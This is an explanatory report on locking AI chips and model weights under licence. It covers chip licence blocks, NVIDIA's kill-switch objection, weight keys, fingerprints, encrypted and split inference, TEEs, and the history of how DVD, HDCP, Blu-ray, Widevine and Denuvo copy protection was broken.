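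Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie estimates this at about 9,000 logic gates with four transistors each, and rounds the total to 40,000 transistors per block. For 10,000 blocks on an NVIDIA H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%.

Petrie treats this as the share of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The estimate is based on published circuits for the separate parts. The paper presents a design, but no chip has been made or tested, so nobody yet knows how well the blocks would resist an attack.

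Reusing old licences should be practically impossible. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.7 trillion licences. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any of the earlier ones is about 1 in 10²⁶. (Petrie gives 1 in 10²⁵, after a multiplication that comes out ten times too high.)

Petrie acknowledges that the nonces may worry operators of air-gapped data centres, and estimates that each chip must send about 10 kilobytes. That is roughly right for 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would send 160 kilobytes, and a site with 1,000 chips would have to send out 160 megabytes of random-looking data at each renewal.

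One of Petrie's alternative designs, meant to remove the need for a random number generator, might also avoid this. Each block makes its nonce from its identification number and a count of the licences it has used. An authoriser that kept the same records could work out the next nonce, so the site would not have to send it. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 one-time fuses in each block.

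### Whom the embedded design is meant to stop

The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret non-government project with perhaps $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A more ambitious goal is to resist a state that possesses the chips and doesn't mind being seen to attack them. The blocks must also not make it possible to steal data or stop lawful users.

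| Attack | Petrie's main defence |
|---|---|
| Disturbing a signature check with a voltage change or a laser | Thousands of separate circuits that make their checks at random times |
| Rewiring the chip with a beam of ions | Parts too small for most common tools, placed next to circuits the chip needs |
| Running only work that avoids the blocks | An audit to confirm that several blocks guard every route through the chip |
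| Adding a hidden flaw during design or manufacture | Taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips |
| Breaking the signature method, perhaps with a quantum computer | Several kinds of block on each chip, some with no cryptography |

Like Petrie's firmware design, this suits a model owner poorly, because a licensee may need to unlock only eight chips to keep using one model. Petrie suggests that a later version could permit computation only with specific weights, which would bring the chip licence closer to a model licence.

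Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in security hardware would displace unprotected chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. If a manufacturer had started in December 2026, this would happen between 2030 and 2034.

### NVIDIA's objection to kill switches

NVIDIA rejects the idea of a remote off-switch in its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out this position in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that he did so after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chips.

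Reber argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA's GPUs are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, and one control over all of them would be a single point of failure. Reber compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Remotely wiping a lost phone is different, in Reber's view, because the software is optional and the user controls it.

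NVIDIA has a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers may avoid a chip that another government can switch off. The worry about a single point of failure is still serious. Petrie's thousands of blocks make the lock hard to break, but they all accept licences from whoever holds the signing key. The design has no stop command that an intruder could send, but an intruder who kept the authoriser offline long enough would stop every chip as its allowance ran out.

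Reber's historical example, the Clipper chip, is weaker. The statement cites it as a case of built-in access that adversaries could exploit, but the chip's best-known flaw let users bypass the escrow system. That flaw suggests a determined user might be able to defeat an off-switch, which is a different danger from a stranger switching off a hospital scanner.

The objection is weaker against a licence on a model. If the custodian's key service fails, the bank loses one model, but its servers can still run everything else. The bank has also agreed to the arrangement, whereas Reber objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. NVIDIA's own architecture for licensed models includes a way to disable key release in an emergency.

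Supporters of chip controls also reply that a lock can be useful without being perfect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips periodically confirm to a trusted authority that nobody has tampered with them, and describes such measures as "not intended to achieve perfect security". They would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, alongside export controls. Imperfect security is reasonable for chips, because each one that stops working leaves a smuggler with less computing power, but it is less reassuring for a model owner, because one theft of the weights can supply any number of copies.

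### When the signing key is stolen or lost

A thief who copied the authoriser's signing key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie builds the matching public key into the chip's circuits so that nobody can change it. The authoriser therefore could not replace the public key after a theft, and chips that relied on that key alone would stay unlocked permanently. A model owner could recover more easily, by putting a new public key in the next version of its program and removing the old version from the approved list.

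Losing every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips, so Petrie recommends keeping backups. Petrie also proposes that a quorum sign each licence, so that a thief could not issue one with a single party's key.

If the signatories cannot agree on renewal terms in time, the chips stop even though nobody has voted to stop them. A longer lease gives the signatories more time to agree, but it also makes a shutdown slower when they want one.

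### Operating licences and uses that never expire

Petrie and colleagues propose "operating licences" for chips with a sealed guarantee processor. An authority could require a licence only for certain actions, such as a very large training run, and grant it after an audit. Or it could require a licence for any use of the chip, which would amount to a remote off-switch.

To limit that power, the chip could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" when its licence ran out. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee that some kinds of computing always stayed possible. One version would permit any work on a group of chips too small to do anything highly dangerous. The guarantee processors would have to check the group's size and restrict its outside connections to stop an owner from joining many small groups into a large one.

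Another version would permit programs that an authority had signed as safe, such as a specific model running with specific safeguards. If the authority signed the most popular models, most chips used only to answer prompts could work without an operating licence. A bank's fraud checks would then keep running during a dispute over its licence to train models.

Petrie and colleagues' design also prevents the authority from permanently disabling a chip. The chips could permanently disable themselves if someone tampered with the enclosure, but this mechanism is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The authority could only let a licence lapse, and a new licence would restore the chip.

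The drawback of the baseline is that the authority cannot withdraw what it has promised always to allow. Making users install a corrected ruleset would be hard, so a loophole in the first one might last as long as the chip. An approved model might also prove dangerous years later, after people had found new ways to misuse it.

A developer could give a customer such as a bank a permanent key to an older, less capable model, which would keep running if the lease on the newer one lapsed. The bank's fraud analysts would then have a fallback, but the developer would have to choose a model it was willing never to revoke.

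## Locks that do not depend on trusted hardware

The bank's token counter, its lease and the release of its key all rely on the TEE in its server. If the bank could read the TEE's protected memory, it could copy the weights and ignore the licence. Researchers have therefore looked for protection that works on an ordinary computer. Some remove part of the model and use the missing part as the key. Others embed marks that expose unlicensed use, or keep the weights encrypted or split even while the model runs.

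### Weights that serve as a key

A neural network's abilities depend heavily on a small share of its weights. An owner can remove those weights, deliver the rest and keep the missing values as a key. Without the key, the model does little better than guessing.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, built a lock of this kind called AdaLoc. It works as follows:

1. In each layer, the owner ranks the neurons (units that combine several inputs into one output) by the total size of their weights.
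2. The owner records the weights of the top 5% and sets them to zero in the copy it delivers.
3. An authorised user writes the recorded values back, which restores the model.
4. To update the model, the owner retrains only the key weights and issues a new key.

Step 4 is the main advance. Under earlier schemes, fine-tuning a locked model for a new task often restored the accuracy that the lock had removed. Wang and colleagues adapted ResNet-152, an image classifier, to CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. Unauthorised users then got 76% to 87% accuracy under three earlier schemes and 1% under AdaLoc.

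| Model and test | With the key | Without the key | Random guessing | After an attacker's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.6% | 10.0% | 10% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 (objects) | 91.3% | 10.0% | 10% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-100 (objects) | 88.9% | 1.0% | 1% | 6.1% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 81.4% | 1.2% | 1% | – |
| BERT, AG News (news topics) | 87.2% | 25.3% | 25% | – |

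The attacker in the last column had the whole locked model and up to 20% of the training data. Retraining only the key usually worked about as well for authorised users as retraining everything, but on a test of sentiment in tweets, the language model DeBERTa scored 66.2% when only the key was retrained and 74.5% when everything was.

AdaLoc's weakness is that an authorised user can copy the model. Once the bank writes the missing values into ordinary memory, it has the complete model. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the key in a TEE, and they leave revocation to future work. Their lock protects a stolen file, but ordinary encryption would also do that without leaving 95% of the weights readable.

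The practical benefit is smaller updates. For a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each, a new key would be about 3.5 gigabytes, compared with 70 gigabytes for the whole model. But Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers, and they caution that a text-generating model's abilities may be spread over more of its weights.

### OML's goal of permission for every prompt

OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) sets out a goal that would suit many model owners. Anyone could download and run the model, but it would work properly only with the owner's permission for each prompt.

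To use the model M on a prompt x, the user sends the owner h(x), a short code computed from the prompt. The owner signs it with a secret key and returns a permission p. The user then runs the locked model, M′, on both x and p. If D measures how far apart two answers are, the lock must satisfy

D(M′(x, p), M(x)) ≤ a for a valid permission,

D(M′(x, p), M(x)) > b for an invalid one,

where b is larger than a. The locked model must also run nearly as fast as the original. An attacker who can inspect all of M′ and has collected N permitted answers should still be unable to build an unlocked copy or forge a permission for a new prompt.

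The owner has to entangle the signature check with the model's own calculations so thoroughly that removing the check ruins the model. If a program just checks the owner's signature and then runs the model, the user can delete the check.

Cheng and colleagues prove that no lock can be perfect against an attacker who has unlimited computing power and can get unlimited permitted answers from the model, because the answers alone reveal what the model does. They also prove that OML is possible if the owner can use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that compute the same thing. They treat this form of OML as an ideal and look for practical substitutes.

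A third theorem concerns the number of answers an attacker needs to copy the model:

N ≈ C × (complexity of the model + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where ε is the error allowed in the copy, δ is the chance that the attempt fails and C is a constant. Halving the allowed error takes about four times as many answers. This gives an owner a theoretical reason to cap use, but C is unknown, so the bank's developer could not use the formula to check whether 3 billion tokens is too many.

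| Construction | How it works | Loss of speed | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Mixes the permission check into the model's code and arithmetic | Almost none | A skilled engineer may undo it |
| TEE | Checks permission inside protected memory | Moderate | Relies on the chip maker |
| Homomorphic encryption | The owner decrypts an answer only if the user has permission | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower | Too slow for large language models |
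| Melange | Protects a small core with a TEE or encryption and obfuscates the rest | Depends on the size of the core | Combines the weak points of its parts |
| OML 1.0 | Plants fingerprints in the model | Almost none | Detects misuse only afterwards |

Cheng and colleagues ruled out trusted execution environments (TEEs) for large models because they believed GPUs with TEEs were unavailable. NVIDIA now sells such GPUs, so that objection no longer applies.

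### Fingerprints that identify a copy

OML 1.0 tries to detect unlicensed use rather than prevent it. The owner fine-tunes the model to give particular answers to a secret list of questions. For example, a copy of the model might always reply "Ledger" when asked to name a grey cat. The owner mixes these questions and answers with ordinary training data so that the model keeps its other abilities.

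A company that hosts the model signs a licence, puts down a deposit and agrees to report every use. Inspectors then ask its public service some of the secret questions. If the service gives a planted answer and the host has not reported that use, the host loses its deposit. An owner that plants a different list of questions and answers in each licensee's copy can also tell whose copy it has found. One match might be a coincidence, but if an unrelated model had a 1% chance of giving each planted answer, the chance of five independent matches would be one in 10 billion.

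If a host fails to report a fraction α of its queries and inspectors send n questions, then

chance of catching the host = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

A host that hides 5% of its queries has a 99.4% chance of being caught by 100 questions. If it hides only 1%, the chance falls to 63%, and the inspectors need 459 questions to reach 99%.

The owner needs a long list of questions because a host that logs its prompts may spot those the inspectors have already used. Cheng and colleagues planted about 1,000 fingerprints in a model with about 7 billion weights while keeping its accuracy close to normal. In a later talk, also titled *OML*, Cheng (2025) reported planting 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B without making the model less useful. The method picks answers that the original model could give but probably would not, so they do not look like gibberish.

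In the 2024 tests, when the owner planted up to 2,000 fingerprints, at least half survived further fine-tuning. Cheng lists several stronger attacks. A licensee could train a new model on the marked model's answers, or several licensees could average the weights of their copies. A host could also filter out suspicious prompts, or look for questions that always get the same answer. If the secret list leaks, the host can block every question on it.

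Fingerprints suit a public service much better than the bank's private one. Inspectors could catch a bank employee who resold access online, but they could not send questions to a model that only the bank's own analysts can reach. As Cheng acknowledges, the owner also cannot take back access once a host has the weights.

### Calculating with encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. Suppose a model has two weights, 3 and 5, and the bank's inputs are 2 and 4. The correct answer is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26.

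The owner picks a secret number, 101, and hides each weight by adding a multiple of it:

3 + 7 × 101 = 710

5 + 4 × 101 = 409.

The bank receives 710 and 409 and calculates

710 × 2 + 409 × 4 = 3,056.

The bank sends 3,056 to the owner, who divides it by 101 and gets a remainder of 26. The bank never sees the weights. To hide the answer from the owner, the bank could first multiply 3,056 by a random number, say 3. The owner would then get a remainder of 78, which the bank would divide by 3 to get 26.

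This toy version is easy to break, so real schemes also add small random errors. These schemes allow only a limited number of multiplications before the program has to refresh the encrypted numbers, which is slow. The program also has to use polynomials to approximate functions that are not simple sums and products, such as the one a language model uses to turn scores into probabilities. The approximation itself does little harm. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79 on a small sample.

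### Calculating with divided weights

In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate together without showing each other their numbers. Using the same tiny model, the owner splits 3 into 60 and 44, which add up to 104 and leave a remainder of 3 after division by 101. It splits 5 into 90 and 16 in the same way. One party gets 60 and 90, the other gets 44 and 16, and neither can work out the weights alone. They calculate

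60 × 2 + 90 × 4 = 480, remainder 76

44 × 2 + 16 × 4 = 152, remainder 51.

Adding 76 and 51 gives 127, which leaves a remainder of 26.

In a licence, the bank could be one party and the owner the other. The bank would want to split its inputs too, so the owner could not read them. Multiplying two split numbers is harder, because the parties need random numbers prepared in advance and have to exchange messages. Comparisons add more work. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) combines many of these steps and runs two-server inference 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as the previous best system of its type. Its standard setting protects the user's input and treats the weights as public, though the method also works with split weights.

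### How slow these methods are

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest of the homomorphic results below. The figure for PUMA, a multi-party system, comes from the review *From Models to Services* (2026).

| System | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Generate one token with a 7-billion-weight model | Three parties' computers | About 5 minutes |
| THEMIS (Fan and colleagues) | Process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B | One H100 GPU | 366.4 seconds |
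| TurboFHE | Same | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| TurboFHE | Same | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |

Ordinary inference on the same prompt needs about 2 × 8 billion × 128, or 2 × 10¹², operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in 5 milliseconds. A real system might take somewhat longer, so TurboFHE on one GPU is roughly 10,000 to 20,000 times slower. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) gives a slowdown of 10,000 to 100,000 times for homomorphic encryption of full language models. At PUMA's speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 hours.

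A licensed model would probably run more slowly under homomorphic encryption than these times suggest. Both systems encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights readable on the server, and Fan and colleagues state that theirs does not protect the weights. Under a licence, the weights would have to be encrypted on the customer's machine. The intermediate results would also be encrypted after the first layer, so almost every later multiplication would involve two encrypted numbers, which is slower than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

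PUMA also assumes that every party follows the agreed procedure, though a party may try to learn what it can from the messages. An owner that could trust its licensee to follow the procedure would have less need for a lock.

### Encrypting only the most important part

*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by encrypting only a few neurons. The owner encrypts the weights of neurons that the model badly needs and sends the client the rest unencrypted. The client runs the early layers, multiplies the encrypted results by a random number and sends them to the owner. The owner decrypts them and sends them back, and the client removes the random number and runs the remaining layers normally.

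With partial encryption, LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, processed a batch of 5,000 images in 190 seconds, compared with 5,647 seconds with full encryption. The fully encrypted weights of one layer took up 151 gigabytes of memory, while the partly encrypted versions needed about 2.5 to 5 gigabytes in all.

Ren and colleagues then tested whether a client could recover the missing weights by retraining the model on a few labelled images. The table shows the results for their stronger protection when the client retrained on 1,000 images. That protection encrypted 75% of the neurons in the first two layers of the two larger networks, which handled traffic signs and objects.

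| Test | Authorised use | Without the encrypted neurons | Recovered by the client | New model trained on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 82.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Handwritten letters | 92.9% | 63.8% | 86.1% | 68.5% |
| Traffic signs | 94.3% | 38.0% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 90.5% | 24.9% | 58.2% | 49.9% |

Ren and colleagues call the protected models relatively resilient and argue that the last few points of accuracy are the hardest to recover. This is reasonable for CIFAR-10, where the client remained far below the original. But on handwritten letters, the readable weights helped the client reach 86.1%, compared with 68.5% when starting from scratch. When half of the neurons in the first two layers were encrypted instead of 75%, recovery on CIFAR-10 rose to 83.6%.

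These figures also cast some doubt on AdaLoc's resistance to fine-tuning. The attacker in that test had up to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and reached only 26.6% accuracy, while Ren and colleagues got 49.9% by training a new network on 1,000 images. The two tests used different networks, but the AdaLoc attacker probably did not use the best method, since training from scratch gave a better result.

A dishonest client can also send the encrypted weights to the owner, disguised as results, and receive them back decrypted. To prevent this, the owner can pass everything it decrypts through an extra layer with secret weights before returning it. In the tests, this reduced accuracy by at most 0.1%. PrivDNN has been tried only on image classifiers, so it is not known whether such a small core could protect a language model.

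### Budgets, revocation and the case for TEEs

An owner can enforce a budget or a revocation without trusting the bank's machine if the bank needs something new from the owner for every answer. This is the case with homomorphic encryption when the owner holds the decryption key, and with multi-party computation when the owner is one of the parties. The owner counts the requests it serves and stops when the budget runs out or the licence ends, so the bank has no counter to roll back or clock to change. PrivDNN could work the same way, but only until the client had recovered a good enough copy.

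The bank would then depend on the owner more than it does under a lease. A leased model can keep running through a short outage, but this one would stop as soon as the connection failed. An isolated site could not use it at all. At 35 million tokens a day, the owner would also have to help process about 400 tokens every second.

Keyed weights alone cannot limit or end the bank's use of the model, because the missing values keep working once the bank has them. The owner can only withhold the next update. Fingerprints cannot limit or end use either, but they take almost no compute to run, so an owner could add them to a model that a TEE protects.

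Most commercial designs use TEEs because they can run a large model at close to its normal speed while hiding both the weights and the prompts. A bank that needed 100 GPUs without protection would need about 108 with NVIDIA's protection, but a million with a method 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. If researchers made that method 100 times faster, the bank would still need 10,000.

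## How copy protection for films, music and games managed keys and was broken

Anyone who buys a film on disc also owns the machine that decrypts it, and that machine must contain the key. The bank's developer has the same problem with its weights. Film studios and game publishers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and attackers have broken most of their copy protection systems. The systems differed in how many customers shared a key and in what the seller could do after a leak.

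### CSS: one key for many DVD players

Studios protected DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Each disc had its own key, which unlocked the film. The disc stored about 400 encrypted copies of this key, one for each "player key" that the licensing body could issue to manufacturers. A player used its player key to decrypt the matching copy, then used the disc's key to decrypt the film. Many players shared each player key.

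In 1999 a group that included the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen released DeCSS, a program that saved an unprotected copy of a DVD's film. The group had found a player key in a software player whose developer had failed to hide it properly.

The studios could have stopped including that player's copy of the disc key on new discs, but this would have locked out every honest customer with the same player and left the discs already sold unprotected. CSS keys were only 40 bits long, and once the method was public, cryptographers soon found shortcuts that recovered a disc key within seconds without any player key. They could then work out the other player keys too, so revoking keys no longer helped.

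### HDCP: separate keys from one master secret

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), developed by Intel, encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. Each device has its own keys, so the licensing authority can blacklist a single device. However, the authority calculates all the keys from one master secret.

Each device has 40 public numbers, all 0 or 1, and 40 secret ones. A version with two of each shows the weakness. Suppose the master secret is this table:

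| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 2 |

Device A has the public numbers (1, 0), so the authority gives it row 1 as its secret numbers, (3, 5). Device B has the public numbers (1, 1) and gets the sum of both rows, (8, 7). To agree on a key, each device multiplies its secret numbers by the other's public numbers and adds the results:

A: 3 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 8

B: 8 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 8.

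An attacker who extracts the secret numbers of both devices can subtract A's from B's to get (5, 2), which is row 2 of the master secret. A's secret numbers are row 1, so the attacker now has the whole master secret and can invent a device C with the public numbers (0, 1) and the secret numbers (5, 2). Both A and B will accept it.

Breaking the real system takes keys from about 40 devices instead of two. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2001) that an attacker with 40 suitable sets of keys can recover the master secret in a few seconds. The attacker can then make new keys that are on no blacklist, so revocation no longer works.

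Hollywood kept HDCP, and five years later Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) found no sign that the flaw had changed the industry's plans. In 2010 somebody published the master key, and Intel confirmed that it was real. A news report quoted in Schneier's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* predicted less immediate piracy than after the break of CSS, because using the HDCP key required custom hardware. But The Register's *Cheap-as-chips kit smashes Intel's HD video encryption* (2011) describes a successful attack by researchers at Ruhr University in Germany with equipment costing about $200.

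HDCP's arithmetic lets any two devices agree on a key without contacting anyone else. A custodian with 40 licensees doesn't need this, because each licensee's machine contacts the key broker. The custodian can choose every key at random, so an attacker who obtains 39 of them learns nothing about the fortieth.

### AACS: a tree for revoking players

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), used on Blu-ray and its rival HD DVD, was built to recover from leaked keys. A disc player may never be online, so each new disc has to carry the information that shuts out revoked players.

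The simplest method would be to give every player its own key and store on each disc a separate encrypted copy of the disc's key for every player that is still allowed. For a billion players, at 16 bytes per copy, this would take up 16 gigabytes of a 25-gigabyte Blu-ray disc.

*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) presented two much shorter methods. Both arrange the players as the leaves of a tree. With eight players, the tree divides them into two groups of four, then into pairs, then into single players.

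In the "complete subtree" method, every group in the tree has a key, and each player stores the keys of the groups it belongs to. Player 3 has four keys: its own and those for players 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. If the authority has revoked no players, the disc needs one entry, encrypted with the key for all eight. To shut out player 3, the disc needs three entries, encrypted with keys that player 3 lacks: those for players 1–2, player 4 and players 5–8.

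The "subset difference" method adds keys for groups with an exception, such as "players 1–8 except player 3". Revoking player 3 then takes one entry. Revoking players 1 and 3 takes three:

- players 1–8 except 1–4
- players 1–2 except 1
- players 3–4 except 3.

Revoking r players never takes more than 2r − 1 entries. In simulations with randomly chosen players, the average was about 1.25r.

A player belongs to too many of these groups to store a key for each, so it stores labels and calculates the keys when it needs them. For every branch of the tree, the authority picks a random label for the top and uses a one-way function to calculate a label for each point below. Anyone with a label can calculate the labels beneath it, but not those above. The player receives the labels of the points just beside its own path down the branch. From these it can calculate the key for any group in the branch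 that excludes only other players, but not for a group that excludes the player itself.

Player 3 gets three labels for the whole tree (players 5–8, players 1–2 and player 4), two for the branch of players 1–4 (players 1–2 and player 4) and one for the pair 3–4 (player 4). It also needs a key for discs made when nobody is revoked, which makes seven in total. For N players, each one stores

½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1

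keys or labels. With 2³⁰ players, or about 1.07 billion, log₂N is 30, and the total is 450 + 15 + 1 = 466.

| Method, with 2³⁰ players | Stored in each player | Most entries needed to revoke 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|
| Complete subtree | 31 | About 20,000 |
| Subset difference | 466 | 1,999 |

Bhattacherjee and Sarkar's *An Analysis of the Naor-Naor-Lotspiech Subset Difference Algorithm* states that AACS uses the subset difference method. Real players appear to store fewer keys than the formula suggests. According to a reader's comment under Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), each player stores 253 keys, because AACS divides the players among 512 smaller trees. The commenter also explains that each small tree has one place with no player, and that when no player in the tree is revoked, the disc has an entry covering everyone except that empty place.

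### The AACS leaks of 2007

Attackers bypassed the tree by reading keys from the memory of software players on PCs. The first keys they published, in the winter of 2006–07, each decrypted a single film. In February 2007 an attacker found a "processing key", which belonged to one of the "everyone except the empty place" groups. The authority had not yet revoked any players, so every disc had an entry for that group, and the key worked on all the discs then on sale.

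The authority revoked the software players involved, and their users had to install updates. New discs no longer had an entry that the leaked key could open. But nobody could alter the discs already in shops and homes, so revocation protected only later releases. In May 2007 the replacement key also appeared online, around the time the first discs using it went on sale.

Like a disc player, an air-gapped site learns of a revocation only when somebody brings in an update, and the licensee may prefer not to install it. Sui and Stinson, in *A Critical Analysis and Improvement of AACS Drive-Host Authentication*, found that a revoked disc drive could block such an update. On a PC, the drive passes the disc's list of revoked drives to the playback software. The software compared the list's version number with that of its stored list before checking the signature. A revoked drive could therefore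 change the number to make the new list look old, and the software would ignore it. The remedy is to check the signature first, and a key broker should do the same with any update to its approved list.

Sui and Stinson also describe an attack in which a revoked drive forwards messages to a valid drive and presents the answers as its own. They propose including each party's identity in the signed messages to prevent this. Designs for model licences need a similar defence, so the signed attestation evidence includes the transport key.

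### Widevine: keys for devices that pass a check

A streaming service can decide whether to release a key each time someone watches a film. The most widely used system for this is Google's Widevine, which Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022), in *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit*, estimate is on more than 5 billion devices. They worked out how it operates on Android phones:

1. The manufacturer installs a "keybox", a 128-byte record that includes a secret key for that device.
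2. The device uses this key to obtain a private signing key from a server.
3. To play a film, it signs a request that contains a nonce and sends it to a licence server.
4. The server returns the film's keys in encrypted form. Each comes with the nonce, a time limit and a list of permitted uses.
5. A later message can extend the time limit.

This closely resembles the bank's arrangement, including the lease. The main difference is how the server verifies that it can trust the device. Widevine relies on the factory key and on a secure start-up process that, according to *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023), loads only signed system software. A model's key broker instead requires fresh evidence of the exact program running.

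Widevine also varies what it releases depending on how secure the device is. At level L1, decryption and video processing happen inside a TEE, and the service can send high-definition video. Devices at level L3 rely on software alone and receive lower-quality video. A model owner could similarly supply its best model only to machines with protected GPUs and a weaker one to the rest.

The L3 software scrambles its own code to hide the keybox, but the keybox, which contains the fixed marker "kbox", still has to appear in memory while the software uses it. In *WideLeak*, a companion study, Patat, Sabt and Fouque searched the memory of a Nexus 5, a 2013 phone, for such patterns and recovered the keybox. They then obtained unprotected video from six services, including Netflix and Hulu, at 960 by 540 resolution. Each service gave all its subscribers the same keys for a given film, so keys obtained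 through one phone could also decrypt other subscribers' copies.

Widevine let streaming services refuse old phones, but most did not. The Nexus 5 no longer received security updates, yet of the ten services tested, only Disney+, HBO Max and Starz refused it. Patat and colleagues conclude that many services care more about reaching customers than about applying the revocation rules. An owner of AI models would face similar pressure, because removing an old server from the approved list could mean losing a paying licensee until the licensee replaced the server.

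A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes an attack harder but not impossible. In 2021 the researcher Zhao broke into Widevine's protected program on a Pixel 4 and recovered the phone's L1 keybox.

Time limits have also failed. *Narrowbeer* (Roudot and Sabt, 2025) describes an attack on Widevine's software-only version for desktop computers that interfered with its sources of randomness and time. The attack produced licences that never expired and that people without a subscription could reuse. If a user can make a program repeat an old nonce, the program will accept an old licence as new. The bank's program also generates nonces when it renews its lease, so it should get its random numbers from the processor rather than from an operating system that the bank controls.

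Careful analysis can find such mistakes before an attacker does. *Formal Security Analysis of Widevine through the W3C EME Standard* used a program that checks security protocols mathematically to find a flaw that could allow unlimited viewing, then proved that a corrected version was secure. The proof covers only the exchange of messages, so it does not rule out an attacker reading a key out of memory.

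### Denuvo: protection for the first few weeks

Denuvo sells software that protects PC games from tampering. When a customer first runs a protected game, the game typically contacts a server and receives a token tied to the customer's computer. Parts of the game's code need this token to work. Checks for the token are spread through the code, so an attacker has to find and defeat many of them.

Other game sellers use repeated online checks, which work more like a lease. In a 2026 headline, the games site VGC reported that PlayStation had "seemingly added a 30-day DRM check" to newly bought digital games. Games that need such checks can stop working if the seller turns off the server.

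Attackers do break Denuvo, but often only after the game has made most of its money. William Volckmann studied 86 protected games released on the Steam store between September 2014 and December 2022. WN Hub's *Study* (2024) gives these estimates of the revenue a game loses:

| When attackers break the protection | Loss of total revenue | Loss for a game that would have earned $50 million |
|---|---|---|
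| In the week of release | About 20% | $10 million |
| Six weeks after release | 5% | $2.5 million |
| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Games that attackers cracked early might have sold differently for other reasons, so Volckmann's method depends on the timing of cracks being close to random. heise's *Games* reports that more expensive or better-reviewed games were not cracked sooner. It adds that publishers could remove the protection after twelve weeks with minimal losses, and might gain customers who dislike such protection. This is one study of one product, but it gives a clear reason to pay for protection that will eventually fail.

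A new kind of attack appeared in late 2025. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) describes a driver that runs in the operating system's kernel, intercepts Denuvo's security checks and answers them with false information about the computer, leaving Denuvo itself in place. Hardware-signed attestation is meant to prevent such false answers.

A model also loses commercial value as better ones replace it, so its owner might be satisfied with a lock that lasted a year or two. That may not be long enough for a model that can help someone attack a power grid, because it will probably still be dangerous after people stop paying for it.

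### One unprotected copy is enough

In 2002 four Microsoft researchers argued that locks on mass-market films and music would fail even if most customers could not break them. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, use "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

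1. Some users of any widely distributed work will obtain it in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy it if they can and want to.
3. Fast connections link the users.

If these assumptions are true, one expert can break the copy protection and everyone else can download the result. Stronger protection then helps mainly by delaying the first copy.

Biddle and colleagues also distinguish between protection that, when broken, fails on one device and protection that fails on every device. Under CSS, a method that worked on one player worked on all of them. A better system would use different secrets in each device, so that an attacker had to start again every time, but this helps only if the contents differ too. If 40 licensees each have their own key and one of them extracts the readable weights, the other 39 keys no longer protect the model, because every file contains the same one.

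A film also has to become visible and audible, so a viewer can record it from the screen or the cable without breaking the encryption, a weakness called the analogue hole. In 2002 a video-capture card that cost about $100 could copy television programmes. A model's answers also have to reach the user, who can use them to train an imitation, which is called distillation. But the model's weights, unlike the picture in a film, never have to leave the protected memory.

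Music was especially hard to lock because the same songs were sold on unencrypted CDs. Biddle and colleagues argued that a locked song was worth less to a buyer than a free copy, so sellers should compete on convenience and price. Apple stopped locking the songs in its iTunes store in 2009. Most customers will pay for something cheap and convenient even when a free copy exists, and DVDs sold far better than the industry had expected even though CSS had been broken.

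The argument's originators point out its limits. Even a weak lock can work well if people share only within small, separate groups. The originators also exclude military and industrial secrets, which few people ever hold, and consider goods sold to companies to be at less risk because companies mostly try to obey the law.

### Laws against breaking locks
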